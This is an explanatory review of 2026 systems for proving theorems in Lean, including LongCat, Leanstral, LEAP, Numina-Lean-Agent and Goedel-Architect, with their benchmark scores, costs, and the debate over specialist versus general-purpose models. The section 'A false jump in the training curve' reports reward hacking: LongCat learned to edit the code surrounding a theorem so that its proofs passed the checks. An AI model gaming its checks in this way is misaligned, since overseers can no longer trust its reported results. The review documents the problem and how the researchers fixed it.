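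3. The tool-using prover tries to prove or disprove each lemma, with three attempts of up to three rounds.
4. If it disproves a lemma, the sketch model revises the sketch.
5. If it can neither prove nor disprove a lemma, the system returns to step 1 with that lemma as the new theorem.

On PutnamBench, the system could break a problem down through four levels. If that failed, it restarted with the lemmas it had already proved and could go through another four levels.

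Each doubling of compute added roughly the same number of solved problems. Most solutions came within the first few hours, but a few took up to 53 hours. On the 2025 Putnam competition, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of 12 problems within nine hours, using up to 40 GPU-days per problem.

The additional models and compute helped less on more advanced mathematics. Of the problems that the prover alone had failed, the full system solved 73% on PutnamBench, 53% on FATE-H and 26% on FATE-X. The researchers attribute the difficulty of PhD-level problems to their complexity and to gaps in Mathlib. Better planning cannot fully make up for missing definitions and theorems, which the prover would have to build itself.

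### LongCat-Flash-Prover

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model that Meituan released in March 2026. It has 560 billion parameters but uses about 27 billion for each token. This single model learned to translate problems into Lean, write proof sketches and prove theorems.

The training examples for Meituan's model came from expert iteration. The model first tried to write a whole proof without tools, then revised failed proofs using feedback from the checking tools, and turned to sketches for the problems that remained. The researchers kept unsolved problems for later rounds, since the model might solve them after more training, and dropped those it had solved every time in at least two consecutive rounds.

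Reinforcement learning on a model this large can become unstable because one program generates the proofs and another updates the model. The two can give the same token slightly different probabilities, even with identical parameters. If the first program gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the second gives it 0.36, GRPO would wrongly treat the ratio of 1.2 as a change in the model.

HisPO, Meituan's version of GRPO, measures this ratio separately from the real changes. It first ignores any attempt where the geometric mean of the ratio over all tokens is too far from 1, then ignores individual tokens with large mismatches in the remaining attempts. The researchers do not compare HisPO with ordinary GRPO, so its effect on the final scores is unknown.

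### A false jump in the training curve

At around step 80 of reinforcement learning, LongCat's success rate on training problems jumped because the model had learned to cheat. The reward program checked that the code compiled and that the target theorem was unchanged, but the model could edit everything around the theorem. Meituan's researchers added a program that analyses the structure of the code and rejects such changes, then resumed training from step 80.

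The cheating model passed the old checks on 999 of 1,024 training problems, but only 286 of its proofs passed the new check. After 16 steps with the corrected reward, the model passed the old checks on 702 of the same problems and the new check on 499. Cheating had therefore inflated the apparent success rate and left the model with fewer valid proofs.

About 29% of the corrected model's apparent successes still failed the new check. The model got no credit for these under the corrected reward, but a benchmark that used only the old checks would have counted them as successes.

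### What tools added to LongCat's scores

The table shows LongCat's results with a nominal budget of 32 attempts per problem, except in the last row.

| Method | MiniF2F | ProofNet | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs without tools | 84.4% | 19.9% | 4.9% |
| Whole proofs with tools | 90.2% | 36.1% | 10.4% |
| Sketches with tools | 93.9% | 47.3% | 28.9% |
| Sketches with tools and tree search, 68 to 118 attempts | 97.1% | 52.2% | 41.5% |

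LongCat is much larger than the 32B Goedel-Prover-V2, but without tools it scored lower on MiniF2F than the smaller model's 88.1%. Its lead came from feedback and sketches, which helped most on PutnamBench. Tree search, which splits hard lemmas into smaller ones, raised the PutnamBench score from 31.7% to 41.5% with the same 118 attempts.

Comparisons with other provers are less reliable. Meituan's researchers replaced benchmark statements they judged mistranslated with versions written by their own model, but many of the competitor scores they list come from earlier papers. An attempt at a short lemma may also take much less compute than an attempt at a whole theorem.

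### Leanstral 1.5

In July 2026 Mistral released Leanstral 1.5, an open model that matches Seed-Prover 1.5 on PutnamBench without a separate informal prover or sketch model. It replaced a first version from March, which Mistral AI's *Leanstral* (2026) describes as a code agent for realistic Lean projects. The new model has 119 billion parameters and uses 6.5 billion for each token, according to Mistral AI's web page *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B*.

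Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in two settings. In one, the model must prove or disprove a theorem and can revise its answer after each message from Lean. In the other, it edits files, runs commands and inspects open goals. When its context fills up, it compresses the earlier work and continues. A modified version of SafeVerify checks the final code, which should block many of the tricks that LongCat learned.

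Mistral trained Leanstral with CISPO, the method that caused entropy collapse in Bailey and colleagues' self-play experiments. The announcement includes no training curves, so it is unclear whether the model's outputs also became less varied or how much reinforcement learning contributed.

Leanstral solved every problem in both halves of MiniF2F. On PutnamBench, Mistral gave it eight attempts per problem and varied the token limit per attempt. The last two columns, calculated from Mistral's results, show the average gain per doubling of the token limit since the previous row.

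| Tokens per attempt | Problems solved (of 672) | Problems added per doubling | Share of unsolved problems solved per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 44 | – | – |
| 200,000 | 244 | 100 | 17% |
| 1 million | 493 | 107 | 31% |
| 4 million | 587 | 47 | 31% |

The number of additional problems solved per doubling fell by more than half at the end, but the share of remaining problems solved stayed the same. The slowdown is therefore expected near the benchmark's ceiling and does not show that longer attempts were becoming less effective.

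Mistral writes that Leanstral beat Seed-Prover 1.5 by 587 problems to 580. But ByteDance used a smaller version of the benchmark, with 660 problems, so Leanstral's percentage is slightly lower (87.4% against 87.9%). Leanstral solved 87 problems on FATE-H, seven more than Seed-Prover. On FATE-X, the PhD-level set, it solved 34, only one more than Seed-Prover, and neither system has come close to solving the whole set.

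Cost is the larger difference. Mistral puts Leanstral's cost at about $4 per problem and estimates Seed-Prover's at $300 or more, based on Seed-Prover's budget of 10 GPU-days. If that budget is an upper limit rather than an average, the real gap is smaller. Even so, Leanstral's results suggest that a single model doesn't need separate planners if it has learned to work on one proof for millions of tokens.

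Leanstral is also useful outside competition mathematics. In one test, it used 2.7 million tokens to prove that a program for storing sorted data runs within a certain time, compressing its context 22 times. Mistral used it to look for bugs in 57 software projects. Leanstral flagged 47 apparent violations of the code's intended behaviour, of which 11 pointed to real bugs, five of them previously unreported.

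Leanstral scored 28.9 with one attempt and 43.2 with eight on FLTEval, a benchmark based on changes to a project formalising Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, scored 39.6 at seven times the cost.

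## General-purpose models working in Lean

In 2026 several groups solved hard Lean problems using general-purpose models without further training. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition with Claude Opus 4.5. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) did the same with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and the 32B Goedel-Prover-V2 solved none of the 12 problems by writing whole proofs, even with 128 attempts at each. The two systems instead let the model check its work with Lean, search Mathlib and divide long proofs into parts. Their success raises the question of how much Lean-specific training still adds.

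### LEAP's graph of goals

LEAP, which comes mainly from Google, handles each goal as follows:

1. Gemini writes a proof in ordinary language, translates it into Lean and revises it when Lean reports errors.
2. If this fails, Gemini plans some lemmas and writes a Lean sketch that proves the goal from them. Only the lemmas may contain `sorry`.
3. Lean checks the sketch, and a language model judges whether the lemmas are relevant and easier than the goal.
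4. LEAP adds the sketch to a graph and treats each lemma as a new goal.

Seed-Prover 1.5 also breaks theorems into lemmas. LEAP's main addition is a shared record of every goal and plan. Suppose that it has two plans for a theorem T:

```
Goal T
  Plan 1: prove lemmas A and B
  Plan 2: prove lemmas B and C
```

One plan for proving a theorem T might use lemmas A and B, and another might use B and C. LEAP has to prove all the lemmas in only one of these plans. If it proves B and then gets stuck on A, it can switch to the second plan and has only C left to prove. A program that stored the plans as separate branches of a tree would have to prove B again. Gemini can also add lemmas that no current plan needs but that may help later.

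Kung and colleagues tested LEAP on Lean-IMO-Bench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. Lean experts wrote and checked the formal statements by hand. The table also includes Aristotle, a prover from Harmonic with components trained for Lean. The first two systems in the table had 128 attempts per problem, while Aristotle, Numina-Lean-Agent and the full LEAP system had two runs.

| System | Basic problems solved (of 30) | Advanced problems solved (of 30) | Total |
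|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Aristotle | 23 | 6 | 29 |
| LEAP without shared lemmas | 22 | 12 | 34 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 | 13 | 36 |
| LEAP | 25 | 17 | 42 |

Kung and colleagues describe this as a rise from under 10% to 70%. The "under 10%" figure fits Gemini's average success rate per attempt (about 2.4%) better than its score with 128 attempts, which was seven problems, or 11.7% of the set.

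Sharing lemmas accounts for eight of LEAP's 42 solutions. LEAP solved every problem in algebra and number theory, and all 18 of its failures were in geometry or advanced combinatorics. Geometry is especially awkward to express in Lean.

Gemini's main difficulty was writing long Lean proofs. When Kung and colleagues gave it a correct proof in ordinary language to translate, it still solved only seven problems in 128 attempts. Feedback helped much more than the supplied proof did. With one initial attempt and up to 20 revisions, Gemini solved 11 of the basic problems, compared with six in 128 separate attempts. Goedel-Prover-V2, which had trained only on first-round repairs, solved two with revisions and three with separate attempts.

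LEAP, like Seed-Prover 1.5, needs a language model to reject sketches that are valid but useless. Without this check, LEAP failed in all eight runs on Putnam problem A5. In one run, it unfolded a definition in one step and folded it back in the next, producing a lemma identical to the original goal.

### Numina's coding agent

Numina-Lean-Agent uses Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, instead of a fixed graph of this kind. Claude Code edits files and runs commands. Liu and colleagues connected it to other language models, a theorem search tool and Lean, and let Claude decide when to use them.

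Claude needed considerable help from those other models. The agent solved four of the 12 Putnam problems without the tool for writing informal proofs and 11 with it. In that tool, one copy of Gemini writes a proof and another checks it. The remaining problem was A5, where Claude kept getting stuck on one lemma. The agent solved A5 by giving that lemma to a separate agent, which got a hint from GPT-5.2.

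Liu and colleagues allowed about $50 per problem, except for B6 (about $300) and A5 (about $1,000). In the Lean forum discussion *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* (Liu, 2026), Joseph Myers asked whether people had chosen these settings after watching earlier attempts, which would make the result closer to a collaboration between people and AI. Liu replied that the team had calculated the costs afterwards and that the agent had separated the lemma on its own. But according to the paper, the team adopted separate agents after several failed experiments on A5, so the perfect score did not come from a single run with fixed settings.

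### Which parts of an agent matter

*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* measures the contribution of each part of a simpler system, AxProverBase. Its designers started with Claude Opus 4.5 alone and added parts one at a time, testing each version on 100 PutnamBench problems:

- Feedback from Lean on the last failed proof gave the largest gain.
- A memory of earlier attempts gave the second largest. When the model kept its own notes, it proved 7% more theorems than when it saw its last five attempts, at a 20% lower total cost.
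- Tools for searching Mathlib and the web helped least.

Without the agent, the Claude and Gemini models tested all solved about 5% of the problems in 20 attempts. With it, the Claude models proved about three times as many as the Gemini 3 models. Knowledge of current Lean still mattered, since bad imports, often from older versions of Lean or Mathlib, caused 33% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors and 0.4% of Opus's.

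AxProverBase solved 54.7% of PutnamBench in a single run with up to 50 revisions per problem. It also solved 66 of the 100 graduate-level algebra problems in FATE-H. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover each solved at most three of those problems in 64 attempts, but they worked without search tools or revisions. AxProverBase could search the web, where it might have found published solutions. Seed-Prover 1.5, which ByteDance trained to use tools, solved 80 of the FATE-H problems.

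Persistence may matter as much as the design of the agent. *AutoformBench* (2026) examines 20 advanced problems that Claude Code solved and a standard proving loop did not. On 18 of them, both systems followed the same mathematical plan, but the loop stopped with one or two gaps unfilled. Claude Code wrote much more Lean but cost less, at a median of $56 per problem against $120 for the loop. Because the comparison covers only problems that Claude Code won, it doesn't show which system is better overall. In *Beyond the Library* (2026), Claude Code with a single tool for checking Lean completed 87% of 189 proof tasks in another project.

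### The Goedel team's change of approach

Several of Goedel-Prover-V2's creators have since built a system around a general-purpose model. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash without further training.

Goedel-Architect plans the whole proof as a graph of definitions and lemmas, then tries to prove all the lemmas in parallel. When a proof attempt fails, the model either disproves the lemma or reports why it got stuck. It then uses these reports to rewrite the plan while keeping the lemmas it has already proved.

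For a 1971 Putnam problem, the plan included the claim that every non-decreasing function f from the natural numbers to the integers with f(mn) = f(m)f(n) is a power function. The model disproved this with the function that is always 0. In the next version, it added the condition f(1) = 1, which rules that function out. The model disproved at least one planned lemma on 292 of the 672 PutnamBench problems.

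Chung and colleagues compared three ways of using the same model on 200 PutnamBench problems.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Whole proofs without tools, 32 attempts | 6.5% |
| Lean and Mathlib search, 32 attempts | 54.5% |
| Goedel-Architect, one run with up to eight revisions of the plan | 76.0% |

On the full benchmark, the first plan led to proofs of 200 problems, and 16 revisions raised this to 508 (75.6%). The total rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of revisions. The run cost $294. With informal proofs to guide the plans and up to four runs per problem, Goedel-Architect solved 597 problems (88.8%) for $986.

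### Where the benchmarks stand

In August 2026 Aleph Prover solved the last of PutnamBench's 672 problems. Logical Intelligence spent up to $100 on each problem, then restarted the unsolved ones with limits of $300 and $1,000, and allowed another $500 for the last few. The cost per problem ranged from 9 cents to $1,469. Aleph also identified 28 formal statements that did not match the original problems. The company checked its corrections by hand, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all of them. The cost figures exclude attempts at those problems made before the corrections.

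Vals AI's *ProofBench* uses more advanced problems and keeps its test set private, which makes it less likely that a model has already seen the solutions. According to Epoch AI, the set has 100 problems at graduate or advanced undergraduate level, and models get up to 40 turns to search Mathlib and run code. The leaderboard also includes Aristotle, which runs in its own setup, so comparing its score with the others does not isolate the effect of specialist training.

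The strongest evidence for specialised systems comes from harder tests. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* collects difficult theorems, most of which already have published proofs in ordinary language. Anyone can submit a Lean proof, which lean-eval checks with a tool called comparator. In a June copy of the leaderboard, ByteDance's Seed Prover was first with 45 problems solved. By late November, Axiom Math's Axiom Prover was first with 264, including the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which Wang and Zahl had already proved. The organisers kept adding problems, so the rise does not measure progress on a fixed set.

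Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* reports an early comparison on 60 of these problems, in which Aleph solved 31, Aristotle solved 27 and Claude Opus 4.7 with human guidance solved 19. On 41 theorems from research papers, the company reports that Aleph solved 14, GPT-5.5 solved 7 and Opus 4.7 solved 6. These are the company's own figures, the systems had unequal budgets, and newer general-purpose models have appeared since.

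On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, a general-purpose model. According to the DoNews article *AI破解黎曼猜想的真正核心，“Lean”到底是什么？*, the proof contains 175,187 Lean files and about 17.4 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that it proves Mathlib's standard statement of the hypothesis, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT rechecked it with Lean's kernel and several independent checkers. Alpöge guided the choice of mathematical approach, so the proof is evidence of what Claude can do with an expert, which benchmark scores don't measure.

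### Is specialist training obsolete?

A group that wants Lean proofs no longer has to train its own prover. Training on Lean may still matter, though, because the companies that make general-purpose models may already have done it.

General-purpose models have clearly learned Lean during training. Without tools, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 67.6% of MiniF2F in 32 attempts, ten percentage points more than the first Goedel-Prover, despite that model's specialist training. Liu credited the Mathlib community's work with making such results possible for models like Claude and Gemini. Developers rarely disclose how much Lean their training includes, or whether they used reinforcement learning that rewarded proofs Lean accepted. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) acknowledges that Claude Sonnet may have seen PutnamBench solutions on GitHub and may have trained with one of the Lean tools in the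 study.

Costs also vary too much for scores alone to settle the question.

| System | Lean training by the system's makers | PutnamBench score | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Architect | None | 75.6% | $0.44 |
| Goedel-Architect with informal proofs | None | 88.8% | $1.47 |
| Leanstral 1.5 | Reinforcement learning with tools | 87.4% | About $4 |
| AxProverBase | None | 54.7% | $12.60 (average over several benchmarks) |
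| Aleph Prover | Fine-tuning for proofs about code | 100% | $74 |

Aleph achieved a perfect score but cost about 50 times as much per problem as Goedel-Architect, which scored 88.8%. Aleph is also not purely general-purpose, because its makers fine-tuned it for proofs about software.

Leanstral 1.5 represents specialist training more fairly than the 2025 provers used in most of these comparisons. It solved ten fewer problems than Goedel-Architect with informal proofs, at nearly three times the cost per problem, but it did so as a single model and uses half as many parameters per token. In none of these experiments did researchers train a copy of a general-purpose model on Lean and compare it with the original in the same system at the same cost, so the number of points the training adds is unknown.

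### The case for small specialists

Some general-purpose models are now very cheap, although low cost is the usual argument for small provers, which can run on one or two GPUs. In *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 50 problems from each of two benchmarks. Two open general-purpose models, Nemotron 3 Super and GPT-OSS 120B, cost less than a cent per correct proof.

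The Goedel models and the first Leanstral did reasonably well on MiniF2F. But with 32 attempts on miniCTX, where the prover must use definitions and lemmas that come before the theorem, they scored over 20 points below every other model. Klingner and colleagues suggest that these specialist models had adapted too closely to self-contained competition problems.

The test probably understates what the Goedel models can do. They received a standard prompt instead of the one they were trained with, and a setting meant to vary their answers seems not to have worked, so extra attempts added nothing. Many of the miniCTX problems also have the same names as Mathlib theorems, such as `PadicInt.valuation_mul`, and newer general-purpose models may have been trained on the proofs.

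A cheap prover can save money even if it fails on hard theorems. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes a run on 1,325 theorems in which GPT-6 Luna tried every theorem first and Claude Opus 5.5 tried only those Luna failed to prove. This cost $643, compared with $1,792 for Opus alone on the same theorems. A small specialist model could take Luna's place, but the experiment did not include one.

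Openness is a stronger argument for specialized provers. When Liu announced Numina-Lean-Agent as open source, the mathematician Patrick Massot asked what "open source" meant for a system that relied on Claude, Gemini and GPT. A company can change or withdraw a closed model, and then nobody can repeat experiments that used it. Specialized provers that can be downloaded avoid this problem, but so do open general-purpose models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Specialized provers have a clearer advantage for research on training when their makers also release the training problems and proofs, as happened with the first Goedel-Prover.

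Small provers may also be useful inside larger systems. Kung and colleagues suggest combining a general-purpose model that plans with a specialist that writes short proofs, but they did not test this. Hilbert, an earlier system, pairs Gemini with Goedel-Prover-V2 in this way. It solved 99.2% of MiniF2F, whereas Chung and colleagues' version, which used DeepSeek-V4-Flash in both roles, solved 83.6% in one run. The lack of a specialist may explain part of that gap, but so may the different planner or fewer attempts. Chung and colleagues estimate that one run of Hilbert on PutnamBench cost about $244 per problem, more than three times Aleph's average.
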